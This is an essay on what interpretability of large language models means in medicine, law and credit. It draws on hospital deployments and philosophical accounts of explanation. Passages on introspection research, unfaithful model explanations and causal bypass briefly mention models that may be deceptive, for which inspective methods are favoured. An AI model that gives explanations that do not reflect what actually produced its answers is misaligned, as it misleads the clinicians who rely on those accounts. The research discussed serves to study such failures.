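# Interpretability of large language models in high-stakes domains: what the concept means and which explanations professionals can use

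## Language models in high-stakes work, and why their answers are hard to account for

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence, is roughly how far a given person can understand why a system produced its output. It matters in hospitals, law firms and banks because people there now use large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text by rules that no programmer wrote. A doctor can ask such a program why a patient's blood oxygen has dropped and get a fluent answer within a minute, but nobody, including the company that built the model, can tell why it gave that answer just by examining it.

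The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs a model of this kind on its own machines. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant. Staff open it from a patient's electronic record and ask it questions in ordinary language. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone may download.

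### From prompt to answer

The text that goes into a model is the prompt. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 entries (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 94 of them in the version that Saint-Luc uses. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, so the list for "discharge" after "wound" comes to differ from the list for "discharge" after "hospital". The layer then transforms each list separately.

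Parameters are the numbers that determine these calculations. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion and uses about 22 billion of them to process any one token. Training produced their values; the developers did not choose them. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next token in a text with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The Qwen team did this over some 36 trillion tokens, then trained the model further to reason and to respond as users prefer. The hospital's copy has the same parameters for every patient, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, change with every prompt.

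At the end of the stack the model has a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

The operator can set the temperature, *T*. Suppose the text so far ends "the most likely cause is", and the only possible continuations are "pneumonia" with a score of 3, "embolism" with 2 and "asthma" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. At 0.5, they are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token until the answer is complete.

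So the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked. In the example, at a temperature of 1, about one run in four would name an embolism, and the rest of the answer would follow from that word. If the model then gives reasons for the diagnosis, it generates them by the same token-by-token procedure.

### Chains of thought and retrieved documents

A chain of thought is text that a model writes on the way to its answer. The review *Critique of impure reason* describes it as breaking a problem into intermediate steps instead of answering directly. The steps are ordinary tokens, and the model computes each new token from the text before it, so later steps can build on earlier results. Users originally obtained chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt, and developers now also train models to write long ones before answering. Qwen3 has a thinking mode and a faster non-thinking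 mode, which doctors can select with a switch in the Brussels interface. A chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but researchers disagree about how far it can be treated as one.

A model may learn a great deal of general medicine in training, but it learns nothing there about the patient who came in this morning. A retrieval system addresses this by finding relevant documents and putting their text into the prompt along with the question. At Saint-Luc, the prompt always includes the date, the clinician's name and role, the patient's age and sex, and the recorded allergies, conditions, medications and immunisations. The software then adds up to 20 signed documents from the hospital's own record, within a limit of 50,000 characters, and the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from the regional health network. For medical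 literature, the model writes a search query, receives a list of documents and selects three, whose contents also go into the prompt.

The doctor gets a linked list of these sources, which shows what material the model had to work with. This is useful because relevant records can be absent. One doctor in the hospital's pilot inferred from the answers that pathology reports were missing, and Griot and colleagues traced an omission to pathology results that the system had indexed incorrectly. But the list does not show which documents affected the answer, and some documents in the prompt may have had no effect on it.

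### What makes a use high-stakes

A use of a language model is high-stakes when errors can do serious harm, a professional is responsible for the decision, and someone may demand reasons for it. One example is using a model to help decide which drugs a patient should go home with.

Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) give an example of this harm in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*. They run Scout, an assistant for searching and summarising patient records in Duke University's health system in North Carolina. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. The clinicians caught it before the task went into clinical use.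 The team now has Scout copy medication information word for word and forbids it to calculate doses.

Clinicians remain responsible when they use these systems. Duke requires users who write and save their own prompts to validate the output every time. Stanford's hospitals gave the same instruction in the training video for their assistant, ChatEHR. They had reason to, since Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that the average summary contained 0.73 statements with no support in the record and another 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one such error, so much of the average comes from the summaries with more errors.

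The patient may ask for reasons, and so may the colleague who takes over the next shift or, much later, a court. The same is true in law and credit, where a judge can ask a lawyer what authority supports a claim, and an applicant rejected by a bank may want to know why.

### What hospital staff use the models for

Most of the work is less dramatic than diagnosis. Saint-Luc began with a one-month pilot among 28 senior physicians and then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it. Griot and colleagues sorted these by purpose:

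| Purpose | Conversations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding specific information | 5,485 | 36.8% |
| Summarising records | 3,954 | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 3,086 | 20.7% |
| Clinical decision support | 1,643 | 11.0% |
| Other, such as translation | 742 | 5.0% |

The 11 per cent of conversations in which somebody wanted help with a clinical decision amounts to about ten a day in one hospital. These conversations are also hard to separate cleanly from searches. In the pilot, Qwen3 itself assigned the categories from each conversation's title and first message, so a request for test results that turned into a discussion of diagnoses would have counted as a search. Summaries also affect decisions, since a doctor who reads one instead of the full record may never learn what it left out.

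Duke's more recent figures show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In the eleven months to August 2026, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks, 40.4% of which were requests for a summary or synthesis. Although Scout's designers did not intend it to diagnose or recommend treatment, 14.7% of the tasks fell into a category that covers calculations, risk assessments and recommendations. Users ask for advice far more often when the product is an assistant for clinical questions. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a small pilot study, participants marked treatment advice as a use in 47 of 90 diary entries.

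Hospitals get little feedback from users on the quality of the answers. After the pilot, Saint-Luc's staff rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies, 90 favourably and 100 unfavourably.

### Why the parameters do not explain the answer

Many hospitals rent access to a model that runs on another company's computers. Saint-Luc instead holds all 235 billion parameters of its model on its own server. Its engineers could in principle record every activation behind an answer, along with the random draws, and repeat the whole calculation. Saint-Luc is therefore a good case for testing whether secrecy is what keeps hospitals from knowing why a model answers as it does.

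They would end up with a correct account of the arithmetic. A prompt with 50,000 characters of records comes to about ten thousand tokens, and for each token the model computes thousands of numbers at each of 94 layers, so the account would run to billions of numbers for a single question. Computers can easily search through that many numbers, so the size is perhaps a smaller problem than the lack of labels. Training adjusted the parameters together to improve predictions, without reserving any one of them for tuberculosis or kidney function. The network's individual units, called neurons, don't correspond neatly to ideas a doctor would recognise either. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, observed that networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron. Finding a neuron that was highly active when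 the model produced a diagnosis would therefore not establish what the activity represented.

Developers are in a better position than hospitals, but their understanding is also limited. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), activations are hard to decode, and the company's earlier tools for studying them give complex results that trained researchers must interpret with care. The post introduces a method that translates activations into sentences, but the company warns that these sentences can be wrong and sometimes include invented details. How and why models behave in certain ways is also "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly.

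Doctors have long used another kind of prediction tool, the bedside risk score, which does not have this problem. CRB-65, a score for pneumonia, gives one point each for mental confusion, a breathing rate of at least 30 a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or more. In *New perspectives on community-acquired pneumonia in 388 406 patients*, 2.4% of patients with a score of 0 died in hospital, compared with 13.4% of those with 1 or 2, and 34.4% of those who scored higher or needed a ventilator on admission. A confused 70-year-old with normal breathing and blood pressure scores 2. The doctor can see that one point is for confusion and one for age, and that the score would be 1 without the confusion, although the score does not explain why confusion goes with a higher risk of death.

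The Brussels pilot combined the two kinds of tool. Geriatricians used the assistant to collect the information needed for HEMORR₂HAGES, a bleeding-risk score for patients with an irregular heart rhythm, whose letters stand for items such as liver or kidney disease, alcohol abuse, older age and anaemia. One doctor agreed with the model's conclusion that the patient needed blood thinners and close monitoring, but found mistakes in its scoring and went through them letter by letter. On the bleeding item, the doctor wanted the model to look for active bleeding, but *Assessing bleeding risk in 4824 Asian patients with atrial fibrillation* defines the item as a previous bleed, which scores two points. The doctor's correction is therefore open to question, and anyone can check it because the score's rules are public and short. No comparable rules exist for checking how the model arrived at its advice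 on blood thinners.

### Three questions about one answer

A doctor reading a language model's answer may ask what led the model to produce it, whether it is correct, and whether they could defend acting on it. These questions call for different evidence, but they are easy to confuse because a good colleague's explanation often helps answer all three.

In another exchange from the pilot, a physician asked the assistant to explain a patient's desaturation, a fall in the oxygen level of the blood. The answer prompted the team to consider tuberculosis, which they had not thought of, and the physician replied that they would now rule it out. Finding out why the model suggested tuberculosis would require experiments on the model, such as removing an old X-ray report from the prompt and running the question many times to see whether the suggestion became rarer. Laboratory tests and imaging would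 show whether the patient had tuberculosis, and the result would be the same if a medical student had made the suggestion. The case for ordering those tests depended on the symptoms, the patient's history, accepted practice and the danger of missing an infectious disease, and a doctor could make it well without knowing how the model works.

An answer can also be correct without being supported by the record. Pilot users reported one hallucination, in a summary which stated that palliative care was under consideration for a patient. The attending physician confirmed that this was true, although nobody had yet written it in the record. A colleague who acted on the summary alone would have had no document to support the decision. Griot and colleagues do not report what led the model to write the statement.

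## What interpretability means

Interpretability concerns what led a model to its answer, not whether the answer is correct or whether a doctor could defend acting on it. Researchers have never agreed on what it takes to know what led to an answer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and that the reasons given for wanting interpretability sometimes conflicted.

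### Following a model or explaining it afterwards

Lipton split the uses of the word "interpretability" into two groups. Transparency means that a person can follow how the model works. Post-hoc interpretability means that a person can get useful information out of a trained model, even if no one can follow how it works.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every step in a reasonable time. The pneumonia score CRB-65 meets this standard because a doctor adds up at most four points. Saint-Luc's model does not, because it uses 22 billion parameters per token, and a person doing one multiplication a second would need roughly 700 years to process a single token. A weaker form, decomposability, requires only that each input, parameter and calculation has its own meaning, as the point for confusion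 does in CRB-65. Lipton also counted algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, will arrive at a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of inputs is too big for a person to simulate, even if every weight has a label. Labeled weights can also be misleading. In one of Lipton's examples, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks.

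Post-hoc methods include written explanations, images that highlight the influential pixels, and lists of similar cases, such as tumours that resemble the patient's. Developers can add them without making the model simpler or less accurate. But Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to please users may produce convincing but misleading ones.

Transparency is a less remote goal for language models than it was in 2016. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained from the start so that any group of words it generates can be traced to parts of the prompt, to concepts people recognise, and to training data. This brings the model closer to decomposability, though it is still nowhere near simulatability. It is competitive with open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

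### When people need an explanation, and how to test one

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They thought some systems do not need it, either because mistakes matter little or because people trust the system after long testing. Their examples include postal sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

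They argued that the need for interpretability arises from incompleteness, because developers cannot write down everything they want from the system. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which statisticians can check against outcomes. If a model gives a group of patients a 70% chance of pneumonia, they can see whether about 70% of the group has it. An incomplete specification might tell a system to choose drugs that control cholesterol but not to consider whether patients will keep taking them. The system's measured performance could look excellent while patients abandon their treatment, and an explanation of its choices might reveal the omission.

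In *Against interpretability* (2019), the philosopher Krishnan called the search for a definition of interpretability misguided. According to *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), she argued that people who define the problem as a lack of interpretability look only for ways to make models more transparent, and so overlook other solutions to the difficulties that opacity causes. She also found that engineers often leave the word undefined or treat its meaning as obvious.

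Duke's remedy for Scout's dosing errors supports her point, because the team could forbid the calculations without finding out why the model had misread the doses. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, cite a similar case, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. Its developers built trust partly by involving clinicians in the work. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used and how the team had validated it, but had no interest in what caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause.

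Erasmus and colleagues reply that the existence of other solutions is no reason to stop defining interpretability, especially while people keep confusing it with related terms. That seems right, but Krishnan's argument does mean that anyone who asks for an interpretable model should say what problem it would prevent. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it may keep a model from working reliably in new settings or keep clinicians and machines from making good decisions together.

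Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted researchers to measure interpretability instead of assuming that they would know it when they saw it. They proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. Doctors might diagnose patients with the explanation, and researchers would compare the results with those that doctors reach with a human colleague's explanation.
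- Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change in the input to change the output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers score a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of branches in a decision tree.

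The simpler tests of interpretability depend on the more demanding ones. Counting the branches of a decision tree makes sense only if someone has already shown that people understand small trees better, and an explanation that helps lay people with a simplified task may not help a doctor with a patient.

### Explanations that nobody can follow

Erasmus and colleagues argue that a complete record of what happened inside a neural network as it classified an image would explain the classification, however long the record was. Their example is a network from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that sorts mammograms by breast density, which affects cancer risk. The explanation would list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The classification can be deduced from these. Philosophers of science have treated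 arguments of this form as explanations since the 1940s, and an argument with a million premises can still have this form.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that a more accurate, more complex model is harder to understand but no less explainable. They hold that understanding depends partly on the reader. For example, a radiologist may not understand an explanation that an engineer can follow. They define interpreting as turning one explanation into another that its audience understands better.

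One way to do this is to narrow the subject, for example from all mammograms to one patient's. Another is to restate the explanation in a more familiar form, and a third is to approximate. If *f* is the network and *g* a simpler model that stands in for it, researchers can measure the mismatch by adding up the squared differences over the inputs of interest:

mismatch = ∫ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x*

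A small decision tree that imitates a network may be easy to read but still differ from the network in many cases. A larger tree can reduce the mismatch, but Erasmus and colleagues note that trees that imitate useful networks tend to become very large, which leaves the reader no better off than with the network itself.

They acknowledge that their theory leaves open what makes an explanation understandable. It identifies what an interpretation should achieve, but researchers need tests like those of Doshi-Velez and Kim to find out whether a particular interpretation achieves it.

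### Different people, different questions

Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik (2019) holds in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time when that person does not know the facts needed to explain it. The facts needed depend on the person's role.

Zednik's main example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone. The clerk who enters applications has to know what goes in and what comes out, including the format of a date of birth. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. A regulator wants to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk, and a rejected applicant wants to know which personal facts affected the decision. Engineers may have to change the variables inside the system, so they need to identify them. Most of the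 others need to know what the system's numbers correspond to in the world, such as a person's income or birthplace, and do not need to look inside it.

In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar list comparable questions for medicine. A clinician may ask which earlier patients resemble the current one, a regulator may ask whether an explicit equation could replace the model, and a patient may ask what they could change to get a better prediction. An explanation that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. A list of similar patients, for example, would be of little use to the regulator.

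### A definition with three blanks

Nyrup and Robinson include these differences in their definition of explainability. They propose that something is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give the audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs for the purpose under discussion.

The emphasis on inference explains why a simple model can still be hard to understand. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using the simple rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels show the turn-off onto a road that leads to the junction, a traffic engineer can work out how roadworks would affect the predictions. The engineer can infer almost nothing from an equally simple rule if the pixels are scattered over several cameras.

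Together, these accounts describe a system as interpretable to a particular person for a particular purpose. It is interpretable to the extent that the person can understand, well enough for that purpose, why it produced its output.

The first blank may hold a whole model, as when a regulator asks whether it treats older patients differently, or one output, as when a doctor asks why the model suggested tuberculosis. People also put medical facts there, often without noticing that they are no longer asking about the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. For example, a doctor can learn from a textbook how tuberculosis lowers blood oxygen without learning anything about the model.

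Nyrup and Robinson use a model from a Beijing hospital to show why the other two blanks matter. The model predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness, and it was right for 88% of patients in an external check. Its developers called it interpretable because it adds up just nine inputs, including the patient's age and activity in known regions of the brain. Nyrup and Robinson largely agree that it is interpretable for neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier research. The claim means much less to relatives deciding about life support. They may care more about how often the model is wrong for patients like theirs, which they cannot learn from its nine weights.

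Writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that interpretability traditionally means that people can understand a model's workings without further processing, and explainability that they need secondary methods to account for its outputs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses interpretability for how models operate in general and explainability for why they produce specific outputs. Research that traces the internal causes of a single answer would be interpretability under the first pair of definitions and explainability under the second. Imrie and colleagues often use the two words interchangeably.

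The words still mark differences worth keeping, as the suggestion of tuberculosis at Saint-Luc illustrates:

| Word | What it concerns | In the tuberculosis case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Whether people can follow the model's own workings | Engineers can read every parameter but cannot follow the calculation |
| Explainability | Whether someone can give an account of why the output occurred | Researchers might find that an old X-ray report prompted the suggestion |
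| Understanding | What a person can do with that account | The doctor could foresee that the suggestion would disappear without the report |
| Justification | Whether there are good reasons to act | Symptoms and history support ordering the tests |

Interpretability links the middle two rows. It is the degree to which a particular person can gain the understanding that their purpose requires. Justification can be strong when interpretability is poor, or weak when interpretability is good. For example, a doctor might understand perfectly that a model suggested a drug because of a typing error in the record, and would then have good reason to ignore the suggestion.

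### Five hard cases

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself make the model interpretable. Saint-Luc has all of its model's parameters, but they do not make the answers interpretable to a doctor for any clinical purpose. Developers, who Zednik notes are often the first to ask for explanations, also need more than the parameters. Published weights do help researchers, who can experiment on the internals of a downloaded model in ways that a rented one may not allow. Their results may then make the model more interpretable to others.

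Theorists disagree, mostly over terminology, about a causal account that is correct but too long to follow. Erasmus and colleagues would call it an explanation that still needs interpreting. Nyrup and Robinson would call it a poor explanation for a doctor, who can infer nothing from it. On either view, the output is not interpretable to a doctor with five minutes at the bedside, though it may be partly interpretable to a researcher who has a month and software to search the account. *Explainable AI in medicine* describes the resulting tension between making an explanation accurate and making it easy to grasp for clinicians, who have little time. Shortening an account means leaving things out, and choosing well what to omit requires knowing what the reader wants to do.

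Suppose the staff of a ward believe their assistant recommends a falls assessment for everyone over 75, and this rule matches its advice in 95 of 100 cases. The assistant is actually responding to mentions of a walking frame, which most of the ward's older patients use. The false rule would do very well in forward simulation. Counterfactual simulation could expose it, because participants would predict no recommendation for a 60-year-old with a walking frame, but the assistant would make one.

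The rule is good enough for a manager who wants to estimate next week's assessments, because it makes the model predictable on that ward. It does not explain why the model gives its advice, so it adds nothing to interpretability as defined here, and it may fail as soon as the patients change. Nyrup and Robinson are more permissive. They concede that even an astrological story about a patient's coma would be a good explanation if its only purpose were to help relatives who believe in astrology tell a coherent story, but they add that relatives usually want the story to be true as well. Moser and Sariyar (2025), in *Explainable Versus Interpretable AI in Healthcare*, recommend that users think of a medical chatbot as having beliefs and intentions, which they call "useful fictions", but they also want users to get facts about the algorithm and the evidence.

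A model can give a medically correct explanation that played no part in producing its answer. For example, a model might advise against ibuprofen for a patient with kidney disease and explain that the drug can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, which is a good reason to avoid it. But when researchers delete the kidney disease from the record, the model might still give the same advice because an old discharge letter says "avoid ibuprofen". In that case, the explanation justifies the advice but is not faithful, meaning that it does not name what actually produced the advice. This may make no difference to this patient's care, but the next patient with kidney disease may have no such letter, and a doctor who took the explanation as a description of how the model reached its answer would wrongly expect the same warning.

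People's explanations of their own decisions are open to a similar doubt. A doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill and later say that the sign was the colour of the patient's skin. Lipton points out that humans have none of the forms of transparency, and that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977) for the finding that people often confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give reasons that were not the real causes. Lipton also gives a less innocent example, of universities crediting applicants with "leadership" or "originality" in decisions that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

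The doctor's account is therefore a post-hoc explanation, and colleagues should not treat it as a record of what happened in the doctor's head, though none of this shows how often doctors in particular are wrong about their own judgments. Colleagues can still use the remark about skin colour to decide what to examine, and someone who has worked with the doctor for years may know when such hunches are worth following.

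### When the system can talk about itself

Unlike the explanation tools that Lipton surveyed, a language model can write its own explanation and elaborate when a doctor asks. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability for what they call agentic interpretability. The model keeps track of what the user knows over a conversation and adapts its explanations, much as a teacher would, to help the user understand the model better. They contrast this with inspective interpretability, methods for studying a model's internals directly.

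In a conversation, what fills the second blank in the definition can change from one user to the next. A haematologist could skip the explanation of a bleeding score that a student needs. But two doctors who ask about the same answer may get different accounts of it, and *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that this makes the explanations hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues recognise this problem and propose that the model write a summary at the end for others to check. They consider their approach less suitable for high-stakes safety work on models that may be deceptive, for which they favour inspective methods.

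Even an entirely cooperative model can explain its answer badly if it has no access to the causes of that answer. Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own instead of merely using them. They then re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better, so the task did not require access to internal states.

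In another experiment, Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues could not run that test on Claude, but they tried it on four open models and added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in this condition too. They seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify what kind of thing it was.

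Other results are more encouraging, though the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

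Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish two ways a self-report can succeed. It can match what the model does, and it can also arise from the process it describes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The training examples showed only the choices. The researchers then asked the model in a separate conversation how much weight each attribute carried.

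Early in training, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers also compared which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting, using 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. This is some evidence that the accurate reports drew on the same internal information as the choices. The setting was narrow, though, and a preference over five attributes is much simpler than a diagnosis.

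A model can also report correctly on its internal state by relying on signals that correlate with that state but have no causal relation to it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They found that ordinary training on examples of correct reports led to causal bypass. Training on internal values that they had deliberately altered made the reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data. So a hospital could not establish that a model's explanations reflect its actual reasons just by checking that they usually fit its answers.

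### What remains in dispute

The theorists disagree about whether an explanation has to be true. Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation must correspond to the world, although an interpretation may approximate it. Nyrup and Robinson hold that whether an explanation must be true depends on its purpose. In medicine the two views will usually agree in practice, because most clinical purposes require accuracy, but they differ on accounts given mainly to reassure.

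They also disagree about who chooses the purpose. Zednik starts from what people in each role need to know to do their part, whereas Nyrup and Robinson start from the purposes of whoever is debating the system, which may differ from what its users want. A rejected loan applicant may only want to know how much more income would have secured the loan. A lawmaker may think applicants should also be able to find out whether their birthplace counted against them, and would not be satisfied by an explanation that gives only the income figure. Nyrup and Robinson treat this as an ethical disagreement about what people should be able to do with an explanation, and more research on the model would not resolve it.

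## Whether a system must be interpretable to be used when the stakes are high

Many writers hold that professionals should not rely on an uninterpretable system when an error could do serious harm. Their argument has three premises:

1. A professional must be able to justify a high-stakes decision.
2. A professional who relies on a system's advice can justify doing so only by knowing why the system gave it.
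3. Only an interpretable system reveals why it gave its advice.

If all three are true, doctors, judges and lenders should not use uninterpretable systems for such decisions. Some critics reply that good test results can take the place of reasons. Others want reasons but disagree about whether to add explanations to opaque models or replace them with models simple enough to understand directly.

### What a professional has to justify

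Almost everyone agrees that professionals owe people reasons, but many of those reasons have nothing to do with how a system works. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When the predicted risk is raised, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first, and knowing exactly how the algorithm works would not settle which of them was right.

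Some philosophers argue that doctors cannot be responsible for a result they cannot explain. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners, which most of them could not fully explain either. Their reply is most convincing when a doctor still makes the decision. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

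### Whether good results can replace reasons

The philosopher Alex John London disputed the second premise in 2019. As Grote summarises the argument, medicine and deep learning both produce tools that work before anyone knows why, so regulators should judge models by the evidence they demand for treatments, preferably randomised trials. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. A convincing theory can also do harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong.

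London concluded that choosing a simpler model over a more accurate one endangers patients unless the simplicity brings a benefit that makes up for the extra errors. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends the preference for interpretable models against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice". It points out that patients may gain little from an accurate model if doctors refuse to use it or misread its output.

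Supporters of the second premise often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients, because hospitals sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. Using the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. London replied that the predictions were right for patients who receive the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use them to decide who needs that care. London proposed restricting each model to the tasks it has been tested for.

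That is good advice, but testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. Researchers noticed the danger because a simpler model trained on the same data had learned the same pattern in a form they could read.

Durán and Jongsma also reject the second premise. They defend a view called computational reliabilism, on which a doctor may believe a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff could not follow its calculations, but they could look at four kinds of evidence:

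- Verification and validation compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of its simplifications.
- The history of earlier implementations shows where such systems have succeeded or failed.
- Experts judge the system and its results.

Such evidence can justify believing that a dose is right, but Durán and Jongsma argue that it is not enough to justify giving it, because the doctor and patient still have to weigh risks and preferences. They also note that reliability depends on where a system is used. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

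Grote thinks this is a promising research programme but too vague to guide a hospital. Durán and Jongsma do not say how accurate or robust a model must be. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable process that succeeds by luck, so a model slightly better than a poor predecessor might meet it.

Grote replies to London that a model's test performance does not carry over to new places the way a drug trial's result often does. Philosophers dispute how far drug results carry over, but models are much more sensitive to their surroundings. Another hospital in the same city may label its data differently, use different cameras or treat a different mix of patients. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, it could not grade many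 of the images because the lighting was poor. Other models seemed to detect Covid-19 accurately from chest X-rays but turned out to rely on features such as text on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

The objection also applies to language models. If a hospital changes the template for its notes, or a supplier replaces the model, last year's test results may no longer apply to the system doctors are using. Still, Grote grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance in other settings. Developers can also train on larger and more varied data, although privacy rules make medical data hard to collect.

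Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, agree with London about diagnosis and treatment. They compare medical AI to a prescription drug, which a doctor may trust without knowing how the trials were designed, because regulators and other experts have examined it. But they report that most AI devices in the United States had reached the market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. The comparison with drugs therefore depends on a kind of review that regulators could require but that most of these devices had not received.

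Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. Suppose a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide which patients get one. The patients who miss out can reasonably ask for rules that the hospital fixed in advance and applied to everyone. Babic and colleagues would use an interpretable model here for the sake of procedural fairness, even if it were less accurate.

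The second premise is therefore too strong as a general rule. A doctor can justify following a model's advice by citing recent tests on similar patients, as long as the tests covered the purpose the advice is used for. Knowing what the model relies on helps the doctor judge where those tests no longer apply. It also matters for its own sake when people have a claim to equal treatment.

### Explanations added to opaque models

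The third premise is that only an interpretable system can reveal its reasons. Many developers hoped to avoid this restriction by keeping the opaque model and adding an explanation. In the usual method, as Babic and colleagues describe it, the opaque model still makes the predictions, while a second, simpler algorithm learns to imitate them and developers present the imitation as an explanation.

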